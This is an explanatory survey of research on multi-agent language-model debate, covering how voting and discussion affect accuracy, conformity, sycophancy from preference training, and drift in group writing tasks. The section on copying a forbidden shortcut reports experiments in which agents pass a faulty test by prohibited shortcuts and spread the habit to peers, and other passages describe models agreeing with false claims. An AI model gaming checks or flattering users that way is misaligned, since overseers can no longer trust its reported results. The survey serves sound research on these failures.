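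Suppose five agents answer independently, each right with probability 0.6, and all the wrong answers are the same. A majority vote at this point is right 68.3% of the time. If discussion then follows the urn model, with these five answers as the starting record, a record with three right answers keeps its right majority in 11/16 of debates, and one with two right answers gains a right majority in 5/16. Since records with three right answers are more common than records with two, discussion loses more right majorities than it gains. In the long run the majority is right only 63.5% of the time, although the expected share of right answers stays at 60%. If every agent instead copied one randomly chosen agent, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as asking one agent.

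Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as an effective number of voters. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is at most *ρ*, then *N* agents are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for the purposes of their error bound. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7.

In Choi and colleagues' measurements on GSM8K, the average Qwen agent's accuracy barely changed between the second and fifth rounds of debate, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the accuracy of the agents' vote fell from 88.7% to 83.3%, or 16 fewer right answers out of 300. On arithmetic, the average agent's accuracy rose by half a point while the vote's accuracy fell by nine points.

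### How flat the average really is

Choi and colleagues describe average accuracy across rounds as "essentially flat". Qwen's average accuracy changed by about one point or less between the first round and the fifth on four of seven benchmarks, but it fell on the other three. It dropped from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, where it fell in every round. The formal logic set has only 126 questions, but a nine-point fall is probably too large to be chance. Llama's arithmetic accuracy, by contrast, rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds.

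The largest change in accuracy may happen before these series begin. A single Qwen agent answered 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly, but the Qwen series starts at 54.0%. If the first entry describes the agents after they have read one another's answers, as the gap suggests, one exchange lowered the average agent's accuracy by 27 points. If accuracy had followed a martingale, it would have stayed near 81%. Agents may have abandoned correct answers, or some may have used so much of their 512-token limit discussing the other responses that they never reached a final answer.

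A more direct test fitted the theory better. Choi and colleagues paused debates on formal logic, ran the next round five times from the same point, and compared the average accuracy after the round with the accuracy before it. The two differed by at most 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. Each agent read responses from only some of its peers, which violates the symmetry condition, so the result also suggests that the condition can fail without much effect in a short debate.

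Even a flat average would be weak evidence for the theorem, because the theorem applies to each question separately. Suppose 80% of agents are right on half the questions and 20% are right on the other half, and everyone then adopts the majority answer. Accuracy rises to 100% on the first half and falls to zero on the second. The average is 50% before and after, even though the outcome on every question was predictable and accuracy on each question did not follow a martingale. Distinguishing this case from a martingale would require grouping questions by how many agents were right at the start and tracking each group's accuracy.

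### Whether agents only count

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that agents register only which answer each peer gave. Under that assumption, a careful derivation counts the same as a lucky guess, so good reasons cannot help. In the experiments, the agents received their peers' full responses and could have checked the working. The proof assumes that any such checking made no difference, but whether the agents did check has to be measured.

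Counting poorly explains why the three agents moved together to 160. An agent that only counted answers would have become less likely to answer 160 after reading 236, −214 and 210, since none of these is 160. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same theory, lists among the theory's limitations that it reduces a change of belief to "simple counting" and leaves out the agent's own thinking.

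The theorem is better read as describing what happens when arguments have no net effect. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses it as a baseline for measuring real debates, and also records whether any agent proposed the right answer. On this reading, Choi and colleagues' results suggest that their small models' arguments did little good on most benchmarks and did harm on a few. The results do not show that this must be true of models that are better at finding faults in one another's work.

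### Majorities and shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from a different picture of how agents read. They suppose that behind every answer is a concept, such as a particular interpretation of the question or a method for solving it. An agent infers which concept is most likely from the question and from its peers' responses, and then answers accordingly. The weight it gives to a concept *θ* is proportional to

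P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × P(response 1 | *θ*) × … × P(response *n* | *θ*)

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each response contributes another. Suppose the question favours the right interpretation by 10 to 1, but each peer's response is twice as likely under a mistaken interpretation. After three such responses, the right interpretation is ahead by 10 to 8. After a fourth, the mistaken one is ahead by 16 to 10. The agent gives the wrong answer despite understanding the question well, because it treats four similar responses as four separate pieces of evidence.

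Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate, a single concept comes to determine what an agent says next. They also prove that as identical copies join a debate, the chance that another round will change the leading concept shrinks to zero. Both results describe very large groups, so they do not establish how strong the effect is among three or five agents. Both also assume that the question and the messages affect an answer only through the concept the agent infers.

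Shared training makes this more serious. In their definition, a model has a misconception if it finds a particular wrong concept more plausible than some true concept for more than half of the questions that arise from the true one. The more agents share the misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Adding other models may not help if they learned from much the same text. A vote has the same weakness, since the misconception also determines the first answers.

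In the urn model, a minority answer wins fairly often, but Estornell and Liu's account predicts that agents will become more and more attached to the majority answer. If agents only adopted the initial majority answer, the vote would not change. The drop in the vote's accuracy in Choi and colleagues' experiments must therefore also have another cause, such as chance swings early in the debate or agents abandoning right answers because of weak arguments.

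Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages that agents read: keeping only the responses that differ most from one another, keeping only those most relevant to the question, and having a model look for misconceptions in the responses and refute them. They report improvements on four benchmarks with models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Filtering for difference can stop a repeated mistake from gaining weight with each copy, but it can also remove the extra support that several independent derivations give to the right answer.

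### What can pull a debate towards the truth

Debate improves the average agent only if right answers influence other agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to test how much this advantage could help. Once an agent gave the right answer, the program froze that answer for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continued to revise. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate (47.6% in the paper's main results for the same arrangement). Its average over the seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the vote's 76.9%.

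Freezing an agent's answer once it is right sets the harm rate to zero, as it does for a single model whose loop stops on a correct answer, but it also makes lucky guesses permanent. Luck seems to have contributed little on the test of which of two replies people preferred. If agents had guessed afresh each round, almost all of them would have been frozen on the right option within a few rounds, but accuracy reached only 59.7%. The agents that were still wrong at the end must have repeated the same wrong choice in every round.

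Choi and colleagues used the majority answer as a substitute for the answer key. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both versions averaged 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote taken before any discussion. The changes mostly kept the first majority from being lost during debate.

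Zhu and colleagues used a signal from within the debate, the agents' confidence. Each agent attached a score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and they extended the counting model so that more confident answers add more to the tally. If right answers carry higher scores on average, the expected belief in the truth rises. In the example with tallies of 6 and 4, suppose right answers count as 1.2 and wrong ones as 0.8. Three right and two wrong answers then move the belief from 0.6 to 9.6/15.2, or about 0.63. If wrong answers carry higher scores, the same rule lowers the expected belief in the truth.

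Language models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right, so Zhu and colleagues trained models on questions with known answers. They rewarded the models for giving confidence scores that matched whether their answers were correct and for making good use of other agents' confidence scores. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B beat the vote on all eight benchmark scores, though often only slightly, with 91.0% against 90.8% on GSM8K and 76.9% against 76.4% on MMLU. On two benchmarks outside the training data, the gains were 1.5 and 3.1 points.

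**Diversity** affects which answers enter the debate. Zhu and colleagues drew ten first answers and kept five, choosing as many different ones as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. That increase is surprisingly large. The selected sets averaged only 0.16 more distinct answers per question, so about three in four of the added answers would have to be right.

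Their proof that diversity helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often. This assumption can fail when agents only count answers. If seven of ten first answers are right and the other three all differ, selecting five for variety keeps all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the expected share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. Yet on GSM8K, Qwen scored 92.0% with this method and 90.8% with the vote, which is some evidence that agents respond to the content of arguments. On MMLU, the method lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 74.3%. A vote over all ten answers would have been a fairer comparison, since the selection had twice as many answers to draw on as the vote did.

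In ordinary debates, the number of different first answers barely predicts whether debate will help. Across 26,624 debates, Zhu and colleagues found that the correlation between this number and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Even the larger correlation explains only about 0.5% of the variation in gains.

**Training for debate** is meant to make the arguments themselves affect what agents believe. Liu and colleagues add a term to an agent's tallies for its own critique of what it has read. If the critique puts more weight on the right answer than the agent currently does, its belief in that answer is expected to rise. The gains shrink as the tallies grow. Suppose an agent starts with a total of 10 and each round adds five peer answers and a critique worth 1, which always places 0.2 more on the right answer than the agent's current belief does. Its belief in the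 right answer then rises by about 1.3 percentage points in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less effective. In the experiments, accuracy on most benchmarks rose for the first few rounds and then declined.

Their training method shows a model two of its own solutions to a maths problem, usually with different answers, and rewards it for giving the right final answer. The best version pairs the model's two most common answers in random order, so the model cannot learn to favour an answer for being first or second. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for five agents and one round of debate.

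| | Usual training: vote | Usual training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Training on maths also improves a model's first answers, so each trained model's debate should be compared with its own vote. For the 8B model, debate was slightly harmful before training but beat the vote by 4.9 points afterwards. However, a debate of this kind uses ten responses and the vote only five. A larger vote by the same trained model, over 32 answers (four on the largest of the sets), did better than the debate, averaging 65.0%. That vote used about three times as many responses as the debate on three of the four sets, so the result does not settle which method makes better use of the same compute.

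Confidence training and debate training both need an answer key before deployment, even though no judge takes part in the debate itself. The debate tends towards the truth because the model has already learned from answers marked right or wrong, and this tendency should be most reliable on problems that resemble the training set.

**Adaptive debate** skips discussion when it is unlikely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the leader, first answered alone. If it assigned a low probability to any token of its final answer, or its probabilities were widely spread, the system asked a second agent to attack the answer. If doubt remained, a third agent was asked to support it. Only the leader revised its answer, so the symmetry condition no longer applied.

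On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with a vote of seven, 74.8% with ordinary debate and 87.2% with the adaptive system. The adaptive system beat the vote by only four questions out of 500, but it used about 1,100 tokens per question instead of 5,200. Ordinary debate used 11,800 and scored lower than the model alone. With GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest MATH problems, ordinary debate beat the vote, 86.4% to 84.7%. That result may reflect a scoring problem, because the same model scored lower on MATH-500, which is broader and easier.

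Yoa and colleagues reconcile the martingale with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which debate beats a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that points clearly to the truth. In that theorem, agents respond to the content of an answer, so one good response can outweigh several poor ones. Yoa and colleagues' own proof of an expected gain directly assumes that seeing a right answer makes the leader more likely to be right. It also assumes that the leader is no worse off when none of its peers is right, which might not have been true of the agreeable agents in the early experiments.

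The leader's answers tended to be more accurate when its token probabilities were higher. In 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 85.5% when every token in the final answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when at least one token had a probability below 0.5. A gate that skipped debate for the high-probability answers would still have accepted the errors in that group, about one in seven answers.

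## How agents adopt each other's mistakes

The martingale theorem predicts that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged if agents only count one another's answers. Accuracy can fall if more agents switch from right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. One suspected cause is conformity, in which an agent adopts its peers' answer because they hold it, regardless of their reasoning. Conformity is hard to measure because an agent that switches to the majority answer may have found the argument for it convincing, or might have switched anyway if it had reconsidered the question alone.

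### Ten copies and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with two control conditions. Ten copies of one model answered each question independently, then revised their answers twice. The most common answer after the third round became the team's answer. In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer along with the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. The prompt included a warning that the peers might be wrong.

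In the first control, agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own answer, so any difference between this control and debate must come from the peers' messages. In the second, agents read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether extra text alone would make their answers worse. But the unrelated text may also have helped agents by giving them an example of coherent reasoning.

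The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including college physics and accounting. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
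| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored below revising alone in every row, but most of the gaps are small. Qwen was tested on 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, giving a margin of error of about 3 points. The other rows use only 100 questions each, with margins of up to 9.8 points. Each experiment ran three times on the same questions, so the repeats provide little evidence of how the models would do on others. The differences between methods are more reliable than the separate scores because the methods were compared on the same questions, but neither of Llama's gaps is statistically significant. At a higher temperature, debate scored above revising alone for Qwen on MMLU-Hard,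 61.7% to 60.0%.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled under all three kinds of revision, even when the agents read about unrelated problems. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of working, so having another attempt probably explains much of this gain.

### How much of the agreement is conformity

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails. The first is adopting the majority answer, which they measure as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. On MMLU-Hard they report 85.5% for Qwen, 80.5% for Ministral and 70.2% for Llama. On GSM-Hard they report 73.4% for Qwen, 26.5% for Ministral and 58.4% for Llama.

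These rates almost certainly include agents that already held the majority answer. Captions in the paper's appendix describe the count that way, and the results with unrelated text support this. With four options, an agent that ignored its peers would match their most common letter about a quarter of the time, and the measured rates in that condition were 24% to 25%. In the first round, before they had read anything from one another, an average of 87.2% of Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer to MMLU-Hard questions, so a match of 85.5% two rounds later does not mean that most agents switched to the majority answer.

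By the third round, 90.1% of Qwen agents agreed on MMLU-Hard after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Reading peers' messages therefore made the agents agree more, but it didn't make them more accurate.

### Right answers lost in revision

The second failure is that peers' text leads agents to abandon correct reasoning. Ministral's harm rate on GSM-Hard was 70.0%, compared with 6.9% to 21.4% for all other combinations of model and benchmark. Its recovery rate was only 10.7%. For Ministral's two rates, the fixed-point formula for self-correction gives an accuracy of 13%, close to the average agent's 14.4% in the last round.

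Conformity is a poor explanation for Ministral's collapse, because its agents agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%). Much of the drop in accuracy came from the additional text. Accuracy was 17 points lower when agents read about unrelated problems than when they revised alone, and another 10.6 points lower when they read about the problem they were solving.

Answer length may also have contributed. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate broke off before giving a readable result, and debate scored 26 points lower than revising alone. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3.3 points. The GSM-Hard experiments kept the 350-token limit, and Ministral's debate answers averaged about 338 tokens, if the published counts cover only the last round. Almost all of these answers were readable, but a scoring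 program can sometimes take a number from an unfinished calculation.

For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate hardly changed the harm rate, which was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% when agents revised alone and 7.1% when they were shown unrelated text. Without the two controls, the errors in debate could easily have been misattributed to the peers.

### Votes that discard the right answer

The third failure occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects a wrong one. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure it by subtracting the team's accuracy from the share of questions on which any agent was right. The largest gap, 32.3 points, was again for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent was right on 53.0% of questions but the team was right on only 20.7%. For the other combinations, the gap ranged from 5.7 to 24.3 points.

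A gap of this kind is normal in any vote, and on multiple-choice questions it can be large by luck alone. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger without any exchange between agents. Llama's was 41.7 points when its agents revised alone and 24.3 points after debate. Debate shrank the gap mainly by removing right answers from the pool, since at least one agent answered correctly on 89.3% of questions when the agents revised alone and on 69.3% after debate.

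Ministral's results on GSM-Hard are better evidence that debate does damage. In 100 of 300 attempts, the team was right when its agents revised alone but wrong when they debated, and the reverse happened in only 17. In 96 of those 100, at least one agent had been right before the debate, and in 56 a majority had been.

### Fewer peers, higher costs and stronger models

Showing each Qwen agent two peers instead of nine made little difference to accuracy, which was 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. Agents also matched the majority nearly as often with two peers as with nine (69.4% versus 73.4% on GSM-Hard, and 77.2% versus 85.5% on MMLU-Hard). Bertalanič and Fortuna infer that minimal exposure to peers is enough to make agents conform, but the matching rate cannot establish this if it counts agents that already agreed with the majority. With two peers, overall agreement on MMLU-Hard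 was 81.6%, about the same as with none.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that a full debate among peers used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, although the lowest ratio in their own counts is 2.2. Nearly all of the increase came from reading. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents read 15,812 tokens per problem in debate and 3,060 when revising alone, but wrote about 2,400 in both cases.

Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same family, scored 58.6% on 100 GSM-Hard questions after debate and 63.0% after revising alone. Its debates converged, in that no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds, and 96.5% of agents agreed at the end. But more than 40% of the teams had settled on a wrong answer.

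Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did better. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised its accuracy from 86% in the first vote to 90%, compared with 87% for revising alone. During the first exchange, 3.3% of answers changed from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. On GSM-Hard, debate scored slightly below the first vote. These differences amount to a few questions out of 100, but they suggest that a model that reasons more reliably on its own may use peers' messages more selectively.

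### Mixed teams and weaker members

Teams of different models should share fewer errors, and a strong majority might correct a weak member. Wynn and colleagues tested teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from strongest to weakest. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and repeated the experiment five times. The table compares each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds, for the teams in which stronger models outnumbered a weaker one and for a team of three Llamas.

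| Accuracy (%) | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine results for teams with a weaker member. The losses for the GPT-4o-mini teams are within the uncertainty of the scores, so the clear evidence comes from the team of two Llamas and a Mistral. That team lost about seven to eight points on every benchmark, roughly twice as much as the team of three Llamas.

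Mixing models sometimes helped. A team with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. In a single run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 50.0% after revising alone. In debate on the same benchmark, ten Llama agents scored 39.3% and ten Ministral agents scored 20.7%. But on MMLU-Hard, the mixed group scored lower after debate (48.0%) than after revising alone (54.5%). Neither paper provides a reliable way to predict which mixtures will work.

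Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. That pattern fits conformity, but it would also appear if the questions only one agent got right were mostly hard ones, on which that agent was unsure.

### Changes that need no peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, dealt with this problem by giving the same agent the same question with and without its peers' answers. They used five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On questions where the copies disagreed, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept when alone, they changed 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw their peers' answers.

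Of these 960 changes, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. About half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer. Where a right answer was available and peer support was comparable, helpful adoption was about nine percentage points more common than harmful adoption.

Over 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time whether agents debated by reading their peers' full reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

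An agent may adopt a wrong answer without believing that a peer gave it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer before asking a model to answer again. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%, while attributing them to numbered but otherwise anonymous people lowered it to 57.4%. With a plain request to double-check, the figure was 10.3%. The six models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and six identical assertions are cruder than a debate, but the result suggests that much apparent conformity is a response to repeated text. Copies of one model naturally produce such repetition because they often make the same mistake.

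### Training for agreeableness

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute conformity largely to training models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the model being trained may learn to agree even when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that models then treat other agents as they learned to treat users.

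Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the first part of this explanation holds. In the idealised version of this training, the probability of each response is multiplied by a weight e^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* is the strength of training, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Let *p* be the original probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief, and let *w*₁ and *w*₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. After training,

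probability of agreeing = *pw*₁ / (*pw*₁ + (1 − *p*)*w*₀)

If the model agreed 20% of the time at first and agreeing responses have, on average, twice the weight of disagreeing ones, it will agree 33% of the time. Agreement increases whenever *w*₁ is greater than *w*₀, but training cannot amplify a response that the model would never give. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this made models agree more. They studied agreement with users, though, and extending their findings to peers is a further step. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a general habit of deferring to the prompt as a plausible link between the two.

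A more direct test goes against the explanation that models conform because they were trained to be agreeable. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared models from four families before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They asked the models questions that they answered confidently and correctly alone, but showed them a unanimous group of peers giving a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the version without assistant training yielded to the group at least as often as the version with it. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the peers' messages were staged, but it is hard to see how agreeableness training could be the original cause of a weakness that existed before it. A model trained only to continue text will often repeat what the text has just asserted, and later training can strengthen or weaken that tendency.

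Wynn and colleagues tried to counteract agreeableness by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. Agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the failures, but the result is weak evidence about the cause because a prompt may fail to override a trained tendency.

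A dissenting peer had a much larger effect. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of three wrong peers with one that argued for the right answer, the model gave up its own right answer 54 to 73 percentage points less often. A peer that only stated the right answer had most of the same effect, so the dissenter's reasoning seems to have mattered less than its presence. This experiment used only questions the models could already answer. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues without that restriction, accuracy rose only from 5.6% with four wrong peers to 14.0% when one of the four was right, but reached 61.2% when two were right.

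Making agents more stubborn in general also makes them ignore good corrections. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a comparison of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which most remedies made models better at resisting mistakes but less open to good corrections. Letting models reason longer improved both their resistance to mistakes and their openness to corrections on problems they could work out, but not on tests that depended more on knowledge.

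### Signs of a healthy debate

If agreement is such a poor guide, the course of the discussion might be a better one. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, scored debates on four properties:

- engagement, or how often agents changed their answers with good reasons
- responsiveness, or how often they moved towards answers with more support among their peers
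- influence asymmetry, or how far a few agents accounted for the others' changes
- balance, which is low if disagreement collapses suddenly or keeps reversing

Influence asymmetry is 1 − *H*/log *A*, where *A* is the number of agents, *H* is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all agents, and *p* is each agent's share of the total influence in the debate. It is 0 if all the agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it. Moderately unequal influence gives a value close to 0. For example, three agents with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% have an influence asymmetry of only 0.05.

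On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, reaching consensus correlated with being right at 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the models. The average of the four process scores (with asymmetry reversed) correlated more strongly with being right, at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, 74% of debates with high process scores ended on the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores.

Part of the last difference comes from how engagement is scored, because the score rewards justified changes of answer and agents usually have to change their answers to overturn a wrong majority. A language model also judged the quality of the reasons, so its judgment of which answer was right may have affected the scores. The agents had different roles, and some could consult outside evidence, so their debates were not always closed loops. The process scores may be useful for spotting a discussion that one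 agent dominates or that ends too early, but they don't replace checking the answer.

### Copying a forbidden shortcut

Agents can also copy one another's conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions required agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade shortcuts that passed the test without solving the problem.

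Only 7% of agents took a shortcut when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94% took one too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The check was outside the agents' conversation, but it was not a trusted judge because it approved work for passing a faulty test.

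Part of the effect came from agents learning what would pass the check. When Vaid told single agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 took a shortcut, even though they had no example to copy. An unattributed example of a working shortcut had a smaller effect, raising the number of agents that took one from 4 to 12 out of 60. Agents therefore seem to have assumed that whatever would be accepted was allowed, although the written rule had not changed.

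Rejection gave limited protection. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, but they stayed in the record as examples of how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents that then saw them there used one.

The behaviour also carried over to new tasks when the same agent continued. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted shortcut took a shortcut themselves, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

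Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted shortcut. GPT-4.1 took a shortcut in 9% of cases without an accepted example and in 86% after seeing one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Most of the other results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about 80% of the agents, and Vaid planted the first shortcut in most experiments. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to other models or kinds of work.

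Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one example could spread. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent took a shortcut in every round, and no work carried a label. The share of agents taking shortcuts rose from 11% in the first round after exposure to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one neighbour that had taken a shortcut, 44% did so themselves, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%.

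Warnings worked less well once the check had approved a shortcut. In smaller teams, 82% of warned agents took a shortcut when the earlier example was marked as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. The habit did not last in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

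## Group discussions that drift away from the task

Agents that write a translation or summary together can keep editing a good text until it gets worse, while agents in a multiple-choice debate can only keep or change their answers. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) call a loss of quality during a debate "problem drift" and measure how often it happens over seven turns of discussion on ten tasks.

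### Scoring every turn

Each debate had three agents, and in the main experiments all of them ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. The same model first wrote three expert roles for each example, such as a professional translator and a native speaker of German. In each turn, every agent read the task, the current solution and the latest messages, and then either agreed with the solution or proposed a better one. A vote at the end of the turn chose the group's answer.

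The agents could see only the current and previous turns, but every prompt repeated the task, so they drifted even though the question was still in view. Open-ended conversations between models have no such reminder and can settle into recurring patterns called attractors.

Becker and colleagues scored the group's answer after every turn against a reference that the agents never saw. If *s*ᵣ is the score after turn *r*, then

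FOCUSᵣ = *s*ᵣ − *s*ᵣ₋₁

A debate counted as drifting if this value was negative in any turn, and as recovering if the score later returned to at least its level before the fall. A multiple-choice answer scored 1 or 0. For a paraphrase, summary or translation, the score was its similarity to one reference text.

| Task | Debates that drifted (%) | Drifted debates that recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
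| Paraphrasing a sentence (ETPC) | 88.6 | 19.8 |
| Translating from German (WMT19) | 76.3 | 8.5 |
| Summarising news in one sentence (XSum) | 74.6 | 19.0 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 20.8 | 44.7 |
| Everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 15.5 | 45.4 |
| Filling a gap by reasoning (WinoGrande) | 14.9 | 39.4 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1 | 25.9 |
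| Algebra word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Questions that need several inferences (StrategyQA) | 6.6 | 18.5 |

The paper's abstract gives ranges of 76–89% for the three writing tasks and 7–21% for "high-complexity tasks", although the measured rate for summaries was 74.6%, slightly below the range for writing tasks.

### How much of the difference is rewording

In one debate over how to translate a German sentence, the group first chose "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending". Two agents wanted something more formal, and in the next turn the group switched to "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". The BLEU score fell from 56.59 to 0, though few readers would call the new version a failed translation. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and the new version no longer shared any sequence longer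 than two words.

Harmless rewording could produce most of the drift on the writing tasks. If a group rewords its text *k* times, and each new wording is equally likely to score higher or lower than the last, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 75% for two rewordings and 87.5% for three. In the average translation debate, the score fell in 1.42 turns, close to the 1.5 expected from three such rewordings. Some of the texts may still have got worse, but the drift rate doesn't measure how many.

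A fall on a multiple-choice question is more serious, because the group has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Such falls are rarer, partly because a group that starts with a wrong answer has no right answer to lose. On MMLU-Pro, about 60% of groups were right after the first turn and 13.1% of debates drifted, so perhaps one in five of the groups that had a right answer lost it at some point.

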